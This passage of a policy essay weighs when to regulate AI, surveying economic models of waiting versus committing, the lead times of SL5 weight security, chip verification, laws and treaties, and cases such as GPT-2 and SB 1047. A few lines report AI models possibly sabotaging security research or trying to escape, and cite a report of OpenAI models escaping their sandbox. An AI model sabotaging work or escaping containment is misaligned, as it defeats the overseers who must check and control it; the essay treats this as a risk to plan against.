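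With the earlier numbers (*p* = 0.3, *K* = 10, *L* = 100) and nothing recoverable, the government should commit if *m* is above 0.26, which is equivalent to the 0.74 threshold for timely evidence (1 − 0.74 = 0.26). If it could recover half the cost, the threshold would fall to 0.13. The lower threshold doesn't apply to verification hardware because its cost can't be recovered, even though the hardware is easy to abandon.

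### The climate precedent

Climate policy involves both kinds of irreversibility. A country that scraps its coal plants early can't easily recover the cost, and much of the carbon dioxide a country emits stays in the air for centuries.

Economists in the 1990s disagreed about whether past emissions or money sunk in abatement equipment would constrain later decisions more. Charles Kolstad pointed out in 1996 that past emissions constrain a government only if bad news would make it want to remove carbon dioxide from the air, because otherwise it can make up for them by cutting harder later. Sunk investment is more likely to be a constraint, so in his work the prospect of learning tended to favour a slower start. Robert Pindyck, in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (2000), also found that more uncertainty raised the threshold for adopting a policy, because adoption commits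 society to a whole path of lower emissions, while waiting another year adds only one year's emissions. Other models of accumulating pollution give the opposite answer when uncertainty about the environment is large enough, so the theory gives no general answer.

These models assumed that learning would happen, but in practice it was slow. A central unknown was climate sensitivity, the amount the planet eventually warms if the carbon dioxide in the air doubles. In 1979 a panel led by the meteorologist Jule Charney put it between 1.5 and 4.5°C. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gave the same range in 2013, after 34 years of satellites, faster computers and far more research. In 2021 it narrowed the likely range to 2.5–4°C. Over those 42 years the concentration of carbon dioxide rose from about 337 to 416 parts per million.

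Money and talent could speed this up only to a limited extent, because the oceans take decades to warm and natural variation hides the signal. In a 1999 model, David Kelly and Kolstad estimated that learning the sensitivity from observed temperatures would take on the order of a century. They also found that people would learn it faster if emissions were higher, because a bigger disturbance is easier to measure.

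Anyone who plans to wait for evidence about AI should take the delay seriously, but Pindyck's argument for waiting does not apply well to AI. It assumes that each short period of inaction does only a little harm. A year of inaction on AI might do no harm, or someone might release model weights that nobody can withdraw.

### Learning by waiting

In most economic models of AI, the irreversible act is adopting or scaling up the technology, so "waiting" means holding AI back. Rinehart, who wants to delay regulation, uses the word in the opposite sense.

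Acemoglu and Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) models an economy whose sectors can each switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may be the kind that causes a disaster. If a disaster happens, some sectors that have switched can't switch back, and the damage is proportional to how capable the technology has become.

Society learns simply from time passing without a disaster. Let *μ* be the current probability that the technology is dangerous and *λ* the rate at which disaster would arrive if it is. Until a disaster occurs, *μ* falls at the rate *λμ*(1 − *μ*). In the paper's example, *μ* starts at 20% and a dangerous technology takes 20 years on average to cause a disaster. After 20 years without one, *μ* has fallen to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%.

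In that example, a sector should switch when

*N* − *O* > *μλη*[ *O*/(*ρ* − *g*) + (*δ* − 1)*N*/(*ρ* − *G*) ]

*N* and *O* are the sector's output with the new and old technologies, which grow at rates *G* and *g*. The discount rate is *ρ*, the chance of being unable to switch back is *η*, and a disaster causes damage equal to *δ* times the new technology's output. The left side is the immediate gain from switching, and the right side is the expected loss from being stuck with the new technology after a disaster.

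Adoption should start slowly and speed up as confidence grows. If the old technology grows at 2% a year and the new one at 2.6%, full adoption takes about 40 years. If the new one grows at 3.8%, full adoption takes almost 60 years. Faster growth slows adoption partly because the potential damage also grows faster. With a discount rate of 4%, raising the new technology's growth rate from 2.6% to 3.8% shrinks *ρ* − *G* from 1.4 percentage points to 0.2, which makes the discounted damage seven times as large. A short delay also matters less when most of the benefits are in the distant future.

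This result holds only if damages are large. If a disaster would cost a sector less than the new technology produces, faster growth favours faster adoption. The estimates of 40 and 60 years also depend on the chosen inputs, and the model cannot handle a technology that grows faster than the discount rate. The direction of the effect is more useful than the dates. If damage rises in proportion to capability, the possibility of a higher ceiling on capability is a reason for more caution now, even though it could also bring greater benefits.

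### Learning by use

Gans (2024) objects in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* that the case for delay depends on how people learn about harms. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society discovers harms at the same speed however little it uses AI, an assumption Gans calls "lab learning". If some harms appear only when people use a system, delaying its use also delays the discovery of those harms.

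His model has two periods. Each unit of adoption brings a benefit *b* and, if AI is harmful, a larger damage *d*. The prior probability of harm is *μ*, and *δ* is now the weight on the second period. If AI is harmful, the chance of finding out in the first period equals the share of the economy that adopts it.

When people can undo adoption, a planner who adopts fully learns the truth and continues only if AI is safe. That is worth

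*b* − *μd* + *δ*(1 − *μ*)*b*

which is positive when *μ* is below (1 + *δ*)*b*/(*d* + *δb*). (The January 2024 draft prints a minus sign in the denominator, but its own expression for the payoff gives a plus.) Suppose *b* is 1, *d* is 3 and *δ* is 0.9. A planner who couldn't learn would adopt only if the chance of harm were below 0.33, but one who learns by use should adopt at anything up to 0.49. The planner accepts an expected loss in the first period as the price of information.

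The experiment has a larger downside if adoption is permanent. With the same numbers and a 0.3 chance of harm, the prospect of learning by use reduces the best initial level of AI adoption from the whole economy to about 59% of it. At 0.35, it raises the best initial level from zero to about 46%. At 0.4, the best first step is to adopt no AI, even with the prospect of learning.

Gans expects laboratory tests to work well when a system behaves in the laboratory as it does outside, and less well when the harm depends on how people respond. For example, a test might show whether a chatbot can write an essay, but not what happens to education once every student has a chatbot. The model fits harms like these, which appear gradually and leave people able to respond. It fits loss of control badly, because nobody could use what they learned from an experiment that ended in a permanent catastrophe.

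### Learning by both

*Technology Speed Limits*, by the economists Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo, allows both kinds of learning. In each period, a firm chooses how far to scale up a technology, which it can never scale back down. The firm learns by reaching higher levels and by spending time at one level, and the two can interact. Some side effects might appear only after a large system has been running for a while, and a new discovery can change how an old test result should be interpreted.

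The regulator knows less than the firm and doesn't know how the firm learns. The firm is more willing than society to take risks because it captures more of the gains or suffers less of the harm. The paper proves that the regulator gets the best worst-case guarantee by limiting how much the firm may scale up each period and adjusting that limit as it learns. A firm that stays below the limit gives up immediate gains so that it can keep the technology small if bad news comes. If even a risk-loving firm thinks this is worthwhile, society should agree, so the regulator only needs to stop the firm from scaling up too fast.

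Koh and Sanguanmoo's earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), identifies a problem with treating the absence of disaster as reassurance. It studies a firm that learns only by developing the technology. At each stage without a disaster, the firm may become just confident enough to continue, although a regulator with the same belief would stop. They call this pattern weak optimism and consider it natural for technologies whose harms are rare and extreme. If the regulator uses a simple tax on research instead of a hard limit, weak optimism can lead to unbounded losses for society.

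### The cost of delay to people now alive

Slowing AI down also delays its benefits, and some people will die before those benefits arrive. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, calculates what this implies for people who are alive today and who care about the length and quality of their own lives. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would cut death rates to those of healthy 20-year-olds, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching immediately, with a chance *x* of killing everyone, increases life expectancy if

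(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any *x* below about 97%. The figure depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the threshold would be 33%.

The choice is rarely between now and never, so Bostrom also calculates how long to wait while safety research lowers the risk. Let *P* be the current chance that a launch would kill everyone and *k* the rate at which research reduces it. Waiting a little longer improves the odds at launch, but some people die in the meantime who would probably have lived to benefit. The gain and the loss balance when

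*P* = (1/40 − 1/1,400) / (*k* + 1/40)

If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, people should wait until it falls to about 19%. That takes 9.4 years from a starting risk of 50% and eight months from 20%. If research halves the risk each year, they should wait until it falls to about 3%.

The best launch date can be very sensitive to the assumed values. With an initial risk of 50% and safety progress of 1% a year, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* finds that launching at once is best. If people discount the future by 3% a year, the best choice is to wait 29 years. If they also expect life after a successful launch to be twice as good, the best choice is again to launch at once.

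Bostrom also models decision-makers who don't know how risky the system is. They start with seven possible values for the chance of catastrophe, from 1% to 99%, and consider each equally likely. They run a new safety test whenever research has cut the risk by another fifth. Testing raised the expected value of the outcome by 0.06% to 3.6% across eight scenarios. In one scenario it shortened the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2, and in another it lengthened the average wait from 1.3 years to 3.2. The gains are small partly because Bostrom assumed infrequent, insensitive tests.

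These calculations give no weight to future generations. Bostrom notes that if future generations count, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they lower the risk of extinction, and he presents his own results as only part of an overall judgment. In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one commenter argued that such a narrow standard shouldn't guide society's decisions. The reply was that voters and governments usually care about even fewer people, since they give little weight to foreigners. Even if that's true, it doesn't justify making a permanent choice on everyone's behalf. The calculations are more useful as estimates of the harm from delay, which the benefits of a long halt would have to outweigh.

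### Capping risk while limiting delay

The "risk ceiling" in the title of Gan's paper is a cap on the monthly chance of catastrophe, not the highest capability that AI can reach. The paper also limits delay, so that a rival doesn't overtake, and the unknown in its model is how productive safety research is.

The model has two sources of danger. State hazard is the danger per month of having a model in operation, and it accumulates for as long as the model runs. Step hazard is the danger of moving to a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet, and it depends on how far capability rises, however long that takes. If *h* is the state hazard per month, *k* now the step hazard per unit of capability, *v* the speed at which capability rises, and *S* the stock of safety knowledge, the total hazard per month is

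(*h* + *kv*) × e^(−*S*)

Both *h* and *k* can change as capability rises. Slowing down spreads the same steps over more months, so it leaves the total step hazard unchanged and adds state hazard. The extra time helps only if people use it to build up *S*, which reduces both hazards. If safety research achieved nothing, limits on capability research that stretched development from 18 months to 30 would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

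The numbers come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. It starts with an AI that fully automates software engineering and ends with one that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, getting from the first to the second takes 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A rival would need about a year to catch up, so no milestone may arrive more than 12 months late. The cap on hazard is about 4.9% a month, or roughly 1.6% for each of three companies.

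Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be 57 times the cap, so research has to halve it about 5.8 times. At the central estimate of productivity, each halving takes 2.9 months even if the lab devotes all its computing power to safety, so reaching the cap takes at least 17.2 months. The lab has 30 months, which gives the minimum productivity of 57% mentioned earlier.

Gan then constructs a policy, called learn-then-replay, that comes close to this bound. For the first year the lab stops developing more capable models and uses all its computing power for safety research. It then follows the original 18-month path a year late. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so capability research that would have needed half of the total a year earlier needs only an eighth. The other seven eighths go to safety research.

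This policy gives the earlier figures of 8% for the remaining risk and 13% for the loss of five-year services. It meets both limits if research is at least 69% as productive as estimated. The remaining risk is 8% if productivity is exactly 69% of the central estimate, and 2% if it matches that estimate. Customers bear the loss early, because they get no services for the first 30 months. The five-year percentage looks small mainly because services are worth much more by the end.

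Evidence about productivity would let a regulator meet the limits with a smaller loss of services. A regulator who could rule out productivity below the central estimate could have the lab learn for only 7.5 months and leave more computing power for customers, who would then lose 4.1% of five-year services. At the central estimate, this leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe instead of 2%, so the regulator would be giving up some of the safety margin to provide more services.

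Gan and Bostrom disagree about when to pause. Bostrom favours developing highly capable AI quickly and then pausing for months or a year or so before deployment, because researchers can learn most from the actual system. In Gan's main scenario the best time to pause is at the start, when the existing model is relatively harmless and researchers can use what they learn to make every later model safer. If research productivity triples as models improve and half of the early knowledge stops being useful, the best time to start a year's pause is month 9.2. But pausing then rather than at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 30% to 27%. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether safety methods developed on weaker models will work on stronger ones.

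Gan acknowledges that the scenario's figures are judgments. The model also assumes that assessors can measure the monthly hazard, that labs obey the rule, and that the danger ends when development reaches the final milestone. The conclusion that slowing down is worth little without productive safety research doesn't depend on the exact figures.

### When the ceiling itself is unknown

Each of these models relies on an assumption about how capable AI will become. The unknown in each is something other than the capability ceiling.

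| Model | What is uncertain | Assumption about capability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acemoglu and Lensman | Whether the technology causes a disaster | Grows forever at a known rate |
| Gans | Whether the technology is harmful | Fixed, with only the extent of use changing |
| *Technology Speed Limits* | Whether the technology is good or bad | Can rise to a known maximum |
| Bostrom | How risky a launch is, in the version with tests | Enough to extend lives greatly after a successful launch |
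| Gan | How productive safety research is | Reaches the final milestone in 18 months at full speed |

Replacing these assumptions with an unknown ceiling changes what people can learn from experience. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, every quiet year is evidence that the technology is safe. A quiet year is much weaker evidence about the ceiling, because AI may not have reached a dangerous level yet. Building a system with a given capability proves that the ceiling is at least that high, but failing to build one leaves open whether somebody else will succeed later. People therefore can't be certain that AI can reach a dangerous level until it has done so.

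In Gan's scenario, three quarters of the full-speed hazard comes in the upper half of the capability range. If AI could never get beyond the midpoint, the chance of catastrophe at full speed would be about 29% instead of 75%, so a regulator would very much like to know whether it can. But at full speed AI reaches the midpoint only after 15.1 months. By then the hazard has been above the cap for two months, and the final milestone is 2.9 months away, about as long as it takes to halve the hazard once. Under learn-then-replay, AI reaches the midpoint at month 27, after the lab has paid for most of the protection.

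The models also let a regulator impose a restriction as soon as it decides to. Safety research takes time in Gan's model, but nobody has to build a verification system before imposing a restriction. In practice, a longer lead time raises *m*, the chance of being late, even if the evidence arrives no later.

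## How long safety measures take to build

Many of the steps in building a safety measure can be done at the same time, so its lead time is usually shorter than the sum of its steps. Engineers calculate the lead time with the critical-path method, which the chemical company DuPont and the computer maker Remington Rand developed in the 1950s to schedule work on chemical plants. The planner lists every step, estimates how long each takes, and marks which ones depend on others. The longest chain of steps that must follow one another is the critical path, and its total duration is the lead time to subtract from the date when AI would reach the danger level.

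### Keeping model weights from a well-resourced state

In a 2024 report for RAND, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues set out five levels of security for model weights. The highest, Security Level 5 (SL5), would plausibly stop a top-priority operation by one of the world's most capable states. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) compares such an operation to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. This draft standard covers only the requirements that take longest to meet.

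A lab at this level would keep its weights on a network with no outside connection, in buildings that let no electromagnetic signals escape. Its chips would protect the model even from an attacker who controlled the computer around them. Nvidia's Blackwell chips don't fully do this because their memory protection depends partly on the surrounding computer. A chip maker can add the missing features only before tapeout, when it sends the finished design to the factory, so a lab that asks too late has to wait for the next design.

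The plan below simplifies such a project. The durations are illustrative, except for the five months of installation, which match the 150 days that Epoch AI, a research group, assumes between finishing a data centre's roof and starting operation.

| Step | Has to wait for | Months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Write the requirements and find the money | Nothing | 3 |
| 2. Design the chips | 1 | 24 |
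| 3. Manufacture and test the chips | 2 | 9 |
| 4. Choose a site and design the building | 1 | 6 |
| 5. Construct the building | 4 | 15 |
| 6. Install the equipment | 3 and 5 | 5 |
| 7. Hire and vet staff | 1 | 12 |
| 8. Attack the finished system and repair the flaws | 6 and 7 | 4 |

The steps add up to 78 months, but the longest chain, which includes the chips, takes 3 + 24 + 9 + 5 + 4 = 45 months. The chain that includes the building takes 33 months, so construction could run a year late without delaying the project, and finishing it sooner would not shorten the project.

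A step that looks minor can determine how long the whole project takes. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private companies can vet their staff well enough on their own or would need the government's help and perhaps new legal authority. If vetting had to wait three years for a new law, the staff chain would take 55 months instead of 19, and the whole project would take ten months longer.

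Thiergart and colleagues mainly pictured the danger level as the point when a lab is close to fully automating AI research. A 2026 report by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, cites statements by leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic that point to full automation by 2028, and a simple METR forecast in which AI does over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. The latest start dates, counting back 45 months from the end of each year, are March 2025 and March 2029. The lab is therefore already late on the first forecast but has more than two years to spare on the second.

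Published estimates for the real project are similar to the 45 months. In the May talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) described the goal as making SL5 possible within three years. By March 2026 the target was 2028 or 2029, and Thiergart and colleagues thought meeting it "requires starting now". IFP separately proposes a national security effort involving two to three years of coordinated government work. Its plan for a secure data centre goes from a feasibility study to a small prototype and then to full construction, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars.

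Thiergart and colleagues want labs to complete the slow steps in advance, so that a lab could switch on SL5 within six months of deciding to. Labs could then make the final decision much later, though the project would not be any shorter.

Plans built from average durations tend to run late even when every average is right. Suppose a project has two independent chains, each equally likely to take 30 or 42 months. Each takes 36 months on average, but the project has to wait for the slower one. Both chains take 30 months only a quarter of the time, so the project takes 39 months on average. A government that starts one average lead time before AI reaches the danger level also has roughly an even chance of being late. In the earlier example, a 26% chance of being late was enough to justify committing at once, so the government should plan with a pessimistic lead time.

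### Verification hardware

Chip-based verification probably takes longer than SL5 because it has to reach other people's data centres. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assesses 20 mechanisms and finds that the ones a treaty would need most are the least mature. One is on-chip metering, in which a chip keeps a secure count of the computations it performs. Ansari cites an estimate by Onni Aarne and colleagues that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop it, and that it would take another four years to spread widely enough, which makes five and a half to eight years in total.

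*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites estimates of two to five years to develop ideal on-chip mechanisms and only months for less secure ones. Harack and colleagues estimate five years for data-centre verification, which is in the same range. These estimates support each other less than independent ones would, because Aarne is one of Harack's co-authors and the proposed agreement may be citing the same work as Ansari.

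States could have some verification much sooner. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check compliance. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews need little preparation, though nobody knows how well they would work against a determined state. Engineers could fit existing hardware with power sensors and some network taps, which intercept data passing between chips, and so avoid the four-year wait for new chips. But Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters could get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. How long verification takes to build therefore depends on how much undetected cheating the parties can tolerate.

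The five-year estimate assumes serious effort, but there has been little since Harack and colleagues published it in July 2025. In August 2026, *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* estimated that about 15 engineers worldwide were working on this full time and that total spending so far was below £15 million. Its author, tomsmilton, runs Amodo, a verification firm that would benefit from more funding, but the small scale of current projects makes the estimate plausible. Amodo's own pilot runs on a single rack of Nvidia chips, according to the firm's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. The startup Lucid Computing has set up racks of servers for a government-funded team to attack. A planner who counts back from the danger level should still allow nearly the full five years.

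### Laws and treaties

The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021. The law entered into force in August 2024, its duties for developers of general-purpose models began a year later, and the Commission gained the power to enforce those duties on 2 August 2026. Of the 63 months between proposal and enforcement, passing the law took 39, and the other 24 were transition periods that legislators chose to include.

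The original proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added most of the rules for these models after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. This took less than four years because they were already considering a suitable bill. Even when a law grants enforcement powers, regulators may lack the tools to use them. Ansari points out that the EU still relies on developers to report their own training computation and has no independent technical way to check the figures.

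A president can act faster without Congress, but the result may not last. The Biden administration's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report large training runs. The next administration revoked it 15 months later, in January 2025.

International agreements vary much more. The states in the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons decided in November 2013 to start discussing autonomous weapons. In November 2026, they agreed to draw up a possible accord by 2028, but ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that they made no commitment to binding rules. The convention has 128 members and decides by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. An accord in 2028 would come 15 years after the decision to start talks, and states would still have to ratify it.

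The Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer was much faster. Formal negotiations began in December 1986, states signed in September 1987, and the treaty took effect in January 1989, just over two years after talks began. But chemists had described the danger in 1974, and governments had started work in 1982 on a framework treaty, the Vienna Convention, which they adopted in 1985. A few companies made most of the chemicals, and substitutes looked feasible. The treaty also let the parties tighten existing limits later without ratifying a new treaty, so the first version didn't have to be strict enough to solve the problem.

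How long an AI safety measure takes to build depends on how much preparation has already been done. The US and China have a dialogue but no framework treaty, so two years would be very fast for a binding limit on training.

### Auditors and evaluators

Companies can hire people within months. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord, a set of voluntary safety commitments, in late September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed on dates with the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates. Each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and publish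 a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold a board-level compliance review by then.

These dates show how quickly a company can sign a contract with an auditor, but the lead time ends only when the auditor can find serious problems and get them fixed. Stan notes that there is no deadline for finishing an audit. Some guidance auditors might use is also incomplete. *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, from the US standards agency NIST, was still a draft open for public comment in September.

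Government evaluators need longer because they have to recruit scarce specialists and persuade companies to give them access. Britain's AI Security Institute grew out of the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023. By mid-2026, according to tomsmilton, it was the only government body outside the US to have received Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing. The institute had tested other models well before then, but it took roughly two and a half years to become a trusted evaluator of the strongest systems.

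### Latest start dates

The table below applies these lead times to the two forecasts for automated AI research. It uses the same two dates for every measure only to make the lead times easier to compare, even though the danger levels differ.

| Measure | Lead time | Basis | Latest start if needed by end of 2028 | Latest start if needed by end of 2032 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| External auditors under contract | 3 months | White House Accord | Autumn 2028 | Autumn 2032 |
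| Trusted government evaluators | 2.5 years | UK AI Security Institute | Mid-2026 | Mid-2030 |
| SL5 security for weights | 2–4 years | Thiergart and colleagues | Late 2024 to late 2026 | Late 2028 to late 2030 |
| Data-centre verification | 5 years | Harack and colleagues | Late 2023 | Late 2027 |
| On-chip metering in wide use | 5.5–8 years | Ansari | Late 2020 to mid-2023 | Late 2024 to mid-2027 |
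| Law with enforcement powers | 5.3 years | EU AI Act | Autumn 2023 | Autumn 2027 |
| Treaty, fast case | 2 years | Montreal Protocol | Late 2026 | Late 2030 |
| Treaty, slow case | At least 15 years | UN weapons talks | 2013 or earlier | 2017 or earlier |

If AI reaches the danger level at the end of 2028, nearly all of these dates have already passed. A government that expects it in 2032 still has to start on data-centre verification and legislation within about a year. The four-year difference between these forecasts therefore matters much less than it seems for the current decision about verification.

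A cap on training needs both a treaty and a way to verify compliance. If diplomats negotiate while engineers build the verification technology, the lead time is that of the longer task, which is five years if the treaty is as fast as the Montreal Protocol. If governments refuse to negotiate until they have seen the technology work, the lead time is seven years. Starting talks early could therefore save two years without speeding up either task.

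### What money, crises and AI labour can shorten

Money helps most where few people are working on a problem. With only about 15 engineers in the field, a modest budget could pay for many more teams to try competing designs at the same time. A government could also start building a secure data centre before the prototype is finished, if it is willing to pay to rebuild parts of the centre later. It could even buy new chips and scrap the old ones early, although factories can make only so many replacements. However many new chips states install, old chips still in use remain a problem, because a cheater might need only a few thousand.

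Trust is much harder to build with money. The US and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting the size of underground nuclear tests in 1974, but it did not take effect until 1990, largely because they disagreed about how to verify it. In a joint experiment in 1988, each country measured an explosion at the other's test site, which helped settle the disagreement. tomsmilton wants states to run similar experiments on AI verification in 2027. More money could pay for the equipment, but each side would still need time to look for hidden functions in hardware it did not design.

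Baker and colleagues argue that a severe threat can make even rivals cooperate fairly quickly, citing the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001. Within ten months of the missile crisis, the US, the Soviet Union and Britain had signed a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They ratified it two months later, so ratification can be quick when only a few governments have to agree. But the ban covered only what states could already verify. It left out underground tests because the parties couldn't agree on the inspections needed to detect them.

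AI labour could shorten research, chip design and the search for software flaws. In one project IFP describes, Anthropic's models achieved a 97% improvement on an open problem in AI safety, compared with 23% for two human researchers given a similar amount of time. But a rival state is unlikely to accept verification hardware just because another country's AI has approved it. Thiergart and colleagues also warn that AI models might sabotage research or try to escape, so people would have to check any security work the models did.

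The same labour also brings the danger level closer. Suppose AI halves the 24 months of chip design in the SL5 example. The chip chain falls from 45 months to 33, the same as the building chain, so the lead time shrinks by about a quarter. If AI also doubles the speed of capability progress, which is roughly what METR estimated at Anthropic, a danger level that was four years away is two years away. A lab that starts today would then finish nine months late, whereas without AI's help it would have finished three months early. To finish in time, the lab would have to halve nearly every step in both chains, including constructing the building and manufacturing the chips.

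## What it costs to commit too early

Long lead times are a reason to start early, but a decision-maker who considers only the harm of being late will commit to too much. Some losses from committing too early are much easier to recover than others.

- **Money.** A government can resell a building, but not the years that engineers spent designing chips for it. It usually recovers little.
- **Rules fixed to the wrong target.** Legislators can amend a bad rule, but by then companies have organised themselves around it and other states may have copied it. Parisi, Fon and Ghei (2001), in *The Value of Waiting in Lawmaking*, compare a law to an investment, because nobody gets back the cost of making one that fails.
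- **Delayed benefits.** Most people receive them later, but those who die in the meantime never do, which is the loss Bostrom weighs against safety.
- **Ground lost to rivals.** In Gan's scenario a rival is about a year behind, so a company that paused alone for six months would use up half its lead. It could restart at once but might never regain the lead. If the rival paused too, neither would lose ground.
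- **Credibility.** People may ignore the next warning if the last one looked false. Disaster researchers have measured this effect.

### The case for waiting, and its main weakness

People often worry that technology changes faster than law, a gap known as the pacing problem. Rinehart uses his real-options argument to claim that when this gap widens, it is often best to wait and see where problems arise while keeping the option to regulate.

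Fast progress makes this argument stronger. We learn far more about AI than about the climate by waiting a year, and a rule written for this year's AI methods goes out of date sooner. Waiting does leave companies unsure what rules they will face, which Rinehart thinks is one reason Meta supports a federal law on children's apps. But he expects a badly designed state law to be worse for companies than the uncertainty.

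The same reasoning can also favour acting, because a rule can preserve options, as protecting the wild land in Arrow and Fisher's example would. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Real Options Analysis Could Help Improve Regulatory Decisions* adds that regulators who are uncertain because they lack data can collect it as part of the regulation.

The main weakness in Rinehart's argument, as with the training limit, is the assumption that regulating later will still work. Even ordinary state laws take time. New California laws usually take effect the following January, and Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, notes that anything faster needs a special route, such as a two-thirds vote or emergency powers. The option to regulate AI expires at the point of no return, but unlike a financial option, it has no known expiry date.

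### GPT-2, 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. Because it feared misuse, it at first published only a version with 124 million. OpenAI then released a medium version in May, a large one in August and the full model in November, according to CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University.

By the time OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November 2019, it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse", and others had released larger models. In a survey, people rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, against 6.72 for the version released in August. OpenAI kept to its schedule anyway, to give other developers an example of a complete staged release.

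GPT-2 was less dangerous than OpenAI had feared, but withholding the full model at first was reasonable given what OpenAI knew. It could release the weights later but couldn't take them back once they were out, and the nine-month delay did little harm. Partners used the time to show that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda, and OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's output. Several outside researchers replicated GPT-2 in whole or in part, so one company withholding its model could not have protected anyone for long.

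OpenAI's policy director, Jack Clark, told MIT Technology Review that the field needed historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research. The staged release of GPT-2 did give later developers a precedent, but sceptics still bring it up when a company describes a new model as dangerous. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, applauded the intent but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". A quieter staged release would have kept most of the benefit and risked less credibility.

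### The pause letter, 2023

In March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asking governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. More than 30,000 people signed, but no leading lab paused, so the episode can only show the downsides of calling for a pause that doesn't happen.

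*Technology Speed Limits* relies on hindsight when it judges the letter's call for a six-month pause premature. At the time, nobody had reliable tests for dangerous capabilities, and six months was a short delay. The proposal was weaker on execution, because governments had no way to verify that anyone had stopped. Still, the shared safety protocols that the letter asked labs to write during the pause would have been useful.

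The letter's later influence is hard to separate from that of ChatGPT and GPT-4, which were already drawing governments' attention. It doesn't seem to have discredited the idea of slowing down, since more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* three years later. *Pacing the Frontier* avoided the earlier letter's main practical problem by asking for the tools first. But the Future of Life Institute found in 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause near certain red lines, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Competition explains this better than a backlash against the letter.

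### Rules based on training computation

The Biden administration's reporting order applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. California's Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) used the same threshold but covered only models that also cost more than $100 million to train. Training computation was an attractive measure because developers can estimate it before they train a model, and at the time it tracked capability fairly well.

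According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), critics of the bill warned that it could come to cover routine models while missing smaller, more efficiently trained ones. They soon proved partly right. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which gained much of its ability from reinforcement learning and from reasoning for longer before it answered. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1. Its base model took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, roughly a thirtieth of the California bill's threshold.

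California's next law, SB 53, used the 10²⁶ figure again after the order that introduced it had ended. SB 53 does count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total, and it requires the state to report on its thresholds every year from 2027. However, the Carnegie Endowment notes that the law still doesn't cover DeepSeek.

Choosing computation was a reasonable first step, but writing a number into law without an easy way to change it is an avoidable mistake. LawAI, a legal research group, calls the computation threshold an "excellent initial filter" and recommends periodic reviews and a designated body to update it. The EU set its threshold lower, at 10²⁵ operations, but Third Way, a Washington think tank, points out that regulators can also designate models below it. Another Carnegie Endowment paper proposes regulating the large companies that build the most powerful models, because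 even an agency with the power to update a threshold may struggle to keep up.

### SB 1047 and SB 53

SB 1047 would have made developers of the largest AI models assess whether they could cause mass deaths or cripple infrastructure, hire outside auditors every year, and keep the ability to shut the models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, objecting in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) that smaller models might prove just as dangerous. He wanted rules informed by an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI. But he also wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, so he was rejecting this bill's design rather than early regulation in general.

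The delay produced *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which a group of experts convened by Newsom published in June 2025, and SB 53, which he signed exactly a year after the veto. The new law is "much narrower than its predecessor", according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state, but they don't have to hire auditors or maintain a shutdown mechanism. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) presents SB 53 as a way to ease the evidence dilemma, because it makes companies disclose evidence that can inform later policy.

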